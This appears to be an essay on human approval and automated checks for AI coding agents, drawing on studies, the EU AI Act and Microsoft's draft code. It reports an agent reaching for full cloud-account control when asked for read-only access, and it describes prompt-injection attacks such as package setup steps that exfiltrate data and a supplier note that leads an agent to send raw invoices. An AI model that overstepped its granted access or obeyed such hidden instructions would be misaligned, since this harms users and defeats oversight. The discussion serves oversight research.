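There is a fairly strong case for leaving routine requests to software, because people add little protection when a good automated check is already in place, and they slow the work down. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. According to the company, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

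Software can also look up facts that a prompt leaves out. Anthropic's check looks for unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. An approver could look these things up too, but would seldom do so for each of a hundred prompts. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The check detected that the role went far beyond the request.

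Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, though it hired outside firms for some of the tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improved version also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, but it missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught.

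Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. With the automated check switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the result is weak evidence that the check added much to the models' own resistance.

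Willison describes an attack that he doubts any such check could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before it runs the tests, and the download program also secretly copies the user's data to an attacker. Each command looks like an ordinary step in setting up a project. He would rather restrict the data and tools an agent can reach, because this limits the damage even if both the person and the software misjudge a command.

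Automated checks have false alarms too. At Gusto, a payroll company, one such check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

Replacing prompts also shifts some of the burden to people who review finished code. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check ship about 25% more pull requests. If their reviewers have no more time than before, they can spend about 20% less time on each one. A company's code could then be reviewed less carefully even if the commands its AI runs are safer.

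### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Simple arithmetic partly supports this advice. Suppose an approver has an hour to review 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous. That allows an average of 3.6 seconds per request. If software passes on only the 20 it rates riskiest, and the dangerous one is among them, the approver has three minutes for each. The approver also has more reason to read them, because 1 in 20 is dangerous instead of 1 in 1,000.

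This arrangement works only if the software recognises which requests are risky. The one-line retry change might never reach a person, since it edits a number in a settings file and deletes nothing. A company could avoid this by having a person review every change to a critical system, however small it looks, but reviewers would then have more requests and less time for each.

Three minutes, or even an hour, may also be too short to judge a change that affects other parts of a system, as Cloudflare's permissions change did. Anthropic's experiment tested single prompts in the middle of coding sessions, so it doesn't show how well people would review a few important changes. The main reason to keep human approval for those changes is the size of the possible damage, because even a modest catch rate is worthwhile when a single mistake could ruin a company.

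### Approval that catches little

An approval step can deter careless work, since people tend to prepare a change better if they know a colleague will read it. If this lowered the share of bad proposals from 20% to 15%, approvers who caught 49% of them would let through about 77 bad changes per 1,000 proposals instead of 102. Without any deterrence, they would have to catch about 62% to do as well. A study that measured only the catch rate would miss this benefit, because the rate would stay at 49%.

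Review can deter careless work only if the author cares about the reviewer's opinion. It could still deter a developer who checks an agent's work before passing it to a colleague. This is less plausible for permission prompts, where no person has prepared the request. Training an agent on people's rejections might lead it to propose safer actions, but a rejection in one session does not by itself improve the agent's proposals in the next.

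Approvers can also learn from what they read. A developer who has followed an agent's changes for months will probably find the cause of an outage faster than one who has never seen the code. The browser-game experiment gives weak support for this, since students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood their programs better than those who had changes accepted automatically. People who approve changes without reading them learn nothing about the system, but may think they know it because they approved everything in it.

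Finally, approval makes someone responsible. Colleagues know whom to ask about a change, and the approver has a reason to take care. But if the approver lacked the time or information to judge the change, knowing who approved it does little to explain why the failure happened. Investigators reading the log in the retry example would find the developer who approved the change, but it would be more useful to discover that three services share a settings file.

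### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that making people responsible for overseeing algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for this oversight. He argues that people cannot do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, front-line staff get the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

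One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial tool's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court did not allow the estimate to decide the sentence, and it required that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits. If a warning doesn't help a judge tell a good estimate from a bad one, it makes the tool easier to defend without making sentences fairer.

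Approval of code could have the same effect. Suppose a company would normally let an agent change live settings only if at most 5% of its proposals were bad. Because a person must approve each change before it goes live, the company accepts an agent whose proposals are bad 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the better agent would have put at most 50 bad changes into the live system without any approval step. The worse agent puts in 102, even though approvers catch 49% of its errors. They would have to catch 75% to bring that number down to 50.

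This argument depends on what the company would have done without an approval step. If it would have used the worse agent anyway, approval still cuts the number of bad changes almost in half. Green's case is therefore strongest where managers overestimate how much approvers catch and so take risks they would otherwise avoid. Those managers are overconfident in the approval process, which can happen even when the approvers know how little they understand.

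Green's evidence concerns decisions about people, such as sentencing. Programmers, unlike judges, can often test a decision before it takes effect, and they can often undo a change afterwards. But his proposed remedy would suit software too. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and he wants the public to review this before the agency adopts the system. Before counting approval as a safeguard, a company could likewise ask for a measured rate at which reviewers catch faulty changes.

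### What Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's online guide, requires companies to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also make it possible for them to keep in mind that people may trust a system's output too readily, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

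Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because an approver can know that people rely too much on AI and still feel sure about the change on the screen. The article sets no minimum catch rate, although a regulator could argue that people who miss six out of seven dangerous commands are not overseeing a system effectively. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that when a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. It adds that human oversight is not meant to deal with every risk.

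Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. Anthropic's counts show why the second person may add less safety than expected, since two confirmations are not much better than one if both people find the same wrong match convincing.

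None of these requirements applies yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws.

Most coding agents will probably remain outside the rules even then. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of something else, but the new regulation excludes systems whose only purpose is to assist users, automate work or improve performance. A medical device or hiring system built with an agent's help may well have to meet the requirements, even if the agent does not.

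Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models the company builds itself, emphasizes control more than understanding. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft that is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would follow it.

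### Stopping a system and judging its proposals

A person can have full power to stop an agent without knowing when to use it. Article 14 requires both power and understanding, but a company can provide a stop button much more easily than ensure that somebody understands the system. Grigorev, for instance, could have stopped `terraform destroy` but thought it would delete only duplicates.

Stopping can work without a diagnosis. An engineer who sees error rates climb can switch off a new feature before anyone knows what is wrong. This helps most when damage builds up slowly and somebody is watching, but it does little against a command that deletes a database within seconds. Stopping the agent after the retry change has gone live would not stop the retries either, because the services would still be using the new limit.

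An approver who can't judge a proposal can still refuse it, but refusing whenever in doubt blocks many good proposals. The programmers who judged assertions had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. An approver with the same sensitivity would have to reject about 75% of good proposals to catch 90% of bad ones. If 20% of proposals were bad, about 9% of those the approver accepted would still be bad.

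## What improves an approver's judgement

Measures to improve approvers' judgement can get them to read a proposal, help them understand it, or make their confidence a better guide to what needs a second look. A measure that does one of these may not help with the others, and most of these measures take time.

### Explaining a change before approving it

An explanation gate requires people to explain in their own words how a change works before they can accept it. It mainly addresses poor understanding. It could also correct overconfidence, since people tend to rate their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it.

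Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested such a gate on 78 novice programmers. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third of them worked without AI, a third used an AI model in the code editor Cursor, and a third used Cursor with the gate, which worked as follows:

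1. The editor blocked any AI-written insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters.
2. A box asked the person to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled "state updates", which are changes to the information the application keeps track of.
3. A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Restating the code earned 1, naming one relevant feature earned 2, and explaining how the parts affect each other earned 3, the pass mark.
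4. Anyone who scored below 3 received two or three guiding questions and had to try again.

People needed 2.4 attempts on average. In most failed attempts, they had repeated variable names or the AI's prompt without explaining cause and effect.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and planted a bug in each program. The bug made the program show a course as added before the server had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the bug and fix it.

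| | No AI | AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on tests of the application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who fixed the planted bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

People who had used the gate fixed the bug almost as often as those who had written their own code. The gate took about 14 minutes of a typical participant's time, and 72% of its users said at first that it was annoying or an obstacle.

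The result probably overstates the gate's benefit. The gate's question and the planted bug both involved state updates, so people who used the gate had already practised the topic of the test. With 26 people per group, the true difference between using AI with and without the gate could also be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

The experiment also does not show that a gate helps people catch errors when they approve a change. Participants knew something was broken and could see the symptom, whereas an approver usually has neither advantage. Sankaranarayanan did not report whether participants who had the gate rejected more faulty code or became better at judging their own understanding.

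An approver could also pass the gate and still miss the danger. For the retry change, they might write that the service will repeat a failed request up to ten times, which gives a slow database time to recover. That answer explains cause and effect but leaves out the other two services. It would be better to ask how many attempts could reach the database if it stopped responding. But to mark the answer, the scoring model would need information showing that three services share the file, and with that information it could simply warn the approver.

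*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence on misplaced confidence, from a study of learners. With 82 novices, the researchers first compared seven ways of making learners engage with AI-written code. Some learners put shuffled lines in order, for example, while others looked for errors the AI had inserted on purpose. The researchers then refined the two techniques that best balanced learning against effort and tested them on 42 people.

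The more successful technique, Lead-and-Reveal, asks learners what the program should do at each step before revealing the code for that step. It brought their estimates of what they could code without AI closer to their actual ability than simply receiving the code or tracing finished code line by line did. It did not increase mental effort compared with simply receiving the code. But people who can judge their own coding ability may still misjudge a particular change. The researchers chose two exercises to pursue further, and neither was finding inserted errors, the exercise closest to an approver's job.

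Both experiments involved novices, and experienced developers may learn less from explaining code they could have written themselves. Gates are also too slow for routine requests. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, each blocked insertion took roughly two minutes, so a developer with 100 permission prompts a day would spend more than three hours writing explanations.

### Looking for counterexamples and running the code

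Approvers can test their understanding of a change by running it under conditions that would expose a mistake. This addresses both poor understanding and misplaced confidence, but only if they choose the right conditions. Programmers who judged AI-written assertions tried a failing example mostly when they already suspected a fault.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tracked such checks step by step as 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests missed. The researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The table shows how far they got in the 71 attempts with usable results.

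| What participants did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, led to more failures than the few cases where people had checked nothing.

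In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. An approver could catch this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. The equivalent check for the retry change is to make a test copy of the database stop responding and count the attempts that reach it.

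The evidence that targeted checks help is correlational, because no participants were randomly assigned to look for a counterexample. Prior suspicion could explain part of the pattern, since people who already suspect that the refunds are wrong will test them. Skill could also explain part of it, since self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, but finding and fixing a defect takes time.

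*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar association among students whose code completion tool sometimes showed them attention checks. Students who accepted more of the tool's suggestions did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at the suggestions did better. Motivated students might both look longer and answer better, so the study doesn't show that slowing people down would improve their answers.

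Dissanayake and colleagues also asked people how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained, they answered 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they had fixed the defect and 3.49 when they hadn't. Approvers might therefore learn more by asking themselves "Did I check this less than usual?" than "Am I sure?" However, finding a defect may make people feel more thorough, which would exaggerate the difference.

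### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. With AI, the usual form is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This mainly addresses inattention, but it also gives people an answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

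Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table combines the results for these three forcing designs and shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

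| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall performance didn't improve, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, the drop in following wrong suggestions was small enough to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than simply waiting.

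Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. On average, they liked the forcing designs slightly less, though this difference could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a problem for companies that choose approval tools by asking users which they prefer.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

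*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on a task closer to plan approval. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. After an initial rating, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

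The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty plans than the what-if group, but neither differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a plan correctly than the "Proceed" group. The paper's summary says the assumptions question worked best at reducing overreliance, but it reliably outperformed only the what-if question used by itself. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although the group that used it accepted the most faulty plans.

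If approvers had to write their own code first, they would lose most of the time that the agent saves. It would be quicker to write down what the change should affect before opening it. Grigorev first stopped his agent because a preview listed far more resources than he expected. An approver of the retry change could note that it should affect only the order service, then compare that with a list of the services that read the file. No study cited here has tested this on people who approve code, and it wouldn't help if the approver's expectation and the list were wrong in the same way.

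### Showing where the risk is

A large change usually looks equally trustworthy throughout, even if the agent guessed at some parts. Marking the risky or uncertain parts could direct a reviewer's attention and help them understand what might go wrong.

Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, developed such a tool with practitioners. Seventeen people described the difficulties of reviewing AI-written changes that span several files, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. In the resulting design, reviewers start with an overview of the change, then look at individual files and finally short pieces of code. The tool shows a risk level for each file and line.

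The researchers showed an animated prototype to 43 practitioners, 63% of whom expected it to reduce their overall review effort. About half expected to spend less effort deciding how far to trust the code. None of them reviewed a change with the tool, so the study measured expectations and not how many errors people caught. About a third of the respondents had also taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable. (The researchers discarded another 54 responses because AI appeared to have written them.)

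A tool that reduces approvers' effort doesn't necessarily improve their judgement, because they may skip the lines it marks as safe. If the tool based its ratings on the agent's confidence or the size of the edit, it could easily mark the retry limit as low risk. Ratings based on which services read the file would be more useful.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did measure errors, in an experiment on permission requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary.

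Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

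| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 0.187 |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 0.164 |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 0.143 |

More information made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just warier. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect seems to have helped further, but after adjustment, the difference from the log could be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The lower (better) Brier scores partly reflect more correct decisions, so they don't show that people became better at knowing which of their decisions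 were wrong.

These screens took about twice as long as the short description and were more tiring. They also depend on software to find the connection between steps. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the approver could get a clear summary that leaves out the danger.

A clearer display can increase misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of a web-browsing agent's actions to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display but were hardly more accurate overall. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new display than when they used the old one. The sample is too small for a precise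 estimate, but the result is a reason to measure confidence as well as speed when testing a new approval screen.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Reducing the number of requests mainly addresses inattention. An automated check can handle routine commands, or users can write rules in advance and decide only the remaining cases. In theory, people then have more time and more reason to read each request.

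Yan's comparison of three permission systems only weakly supports this. One group was asked to approve every action in the simulated day. For another, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, and could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

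| | Approving every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

With automated review, seven of the ten actions people saw were overreaching, compared with seven of 18 for people asked to approve every action. Despite this higher share, people with automated review blocked no more of the overreaching actions. The session took only about 11 minutes, so people had little time to grow tired of prompts. Fewer requests might help more over a working day.

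Users' own rules did about 20 percentage points worse than approving every action, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between users' rules and automated review was less certain. The rules themselves allowed few actions, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. People personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

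People who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Stricter people who chose "never" did not see those prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining requests. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the rules group's 39.6% blocking rate already includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people felt protected by their rules and checked the prompts less carefully. Yan did not test this, and assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

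Software could also write the rules for users by learning from what they approve. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. If software did treat them that way, a developer who clicked yes fifty times without reading would end up with a rule that lets later commands run without review.

Approvers can make fewer, larger decisions, for example by approving a whole stage of work at once. In a study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress during a task instead of only at the end, but this preference doesn't show whether they caught more problems. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The oversight method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well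 they could correct them. Grouping decisions may therefore save attention without helping people recognise a bad proposal.

### Planted errors with feedback

Approvers rarely find out what they missed. A company can change this by mixing faulty proposals in with real ones and telling approvers afterwards which of the faulty ones they accepted. Airports do something similar with luggage screeners. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they spotted it.

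A company can estimate an approver's catch rate by planting errors, but it needs to plant many for a precise estimate. If an approver catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If the approver catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. Small teams may therefore have to pool their results.

The test also needs sound proposals, or an approver who rejects everything will get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes to test the checks on its AI-written code. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. A reviewer can reject a faulty change for an unrelated reason, however. The researchers had an AI model read the reasons for rejection, and for 44 of the 46 defects that one reviewer in the pipeline rejected, the reason was the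 planted defect. The study did not measure human approvers, but the same design would work for them.

Approvers would also state their confidence in each verdict before they get feedback, so that their calibration can be measured. Showing them how often they were right when they felt sure directly addresses misplaced confidence. The chance that any proposal is a test gives them a reason to pay attention.

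The best evidence on coding agents so far suggests that feedback improves checking more than it improves self-knowledge. After three of the six tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. One participant said that failing a task after feeling good about it "made me think there might be a trap".

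Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Since performance improved, participants were probably less overconfident than before, but their confidence was still a poor guide to which solutions were wrong. In the second round, it averaged 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they hadn't. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants also got results for only three tasks, which is very little feedback for learning calibration.

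The extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that occasional training sessions may not be enough.

Frequent planted errors change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If one in 1,000 real requests is bad and a company adds 20 planted bad requests to every 1,000 real ones, about one request in 49 is bad. Approvers have more reason to read each request, and may catch a larger share of the real errors. But the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continues, and approvers may also start to reject more good requests.

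Luggage screening is also an imperfect model for code approval, because screeners look for a known set of dangerous objects, while a bad change can look exactly like a good one. In Dissanayake's study, people fixed between 8% and 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task, so a catch rate depends heavily on which errors a company plants. An approver who gets good at spotting deleted files may learn nothing about retry limits but still feel more confident about them.

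Planted errors must never take effect. Anthropic prevented this in its experiment by changing only the command displayed in the prompt. If the error were planted in a finished diff, the company would have to withdraw the change as soon as someone approved it, before other developers built on it. Reviewers also spend time on proposals that nobody intends to use, and some may resent being tested without warning.
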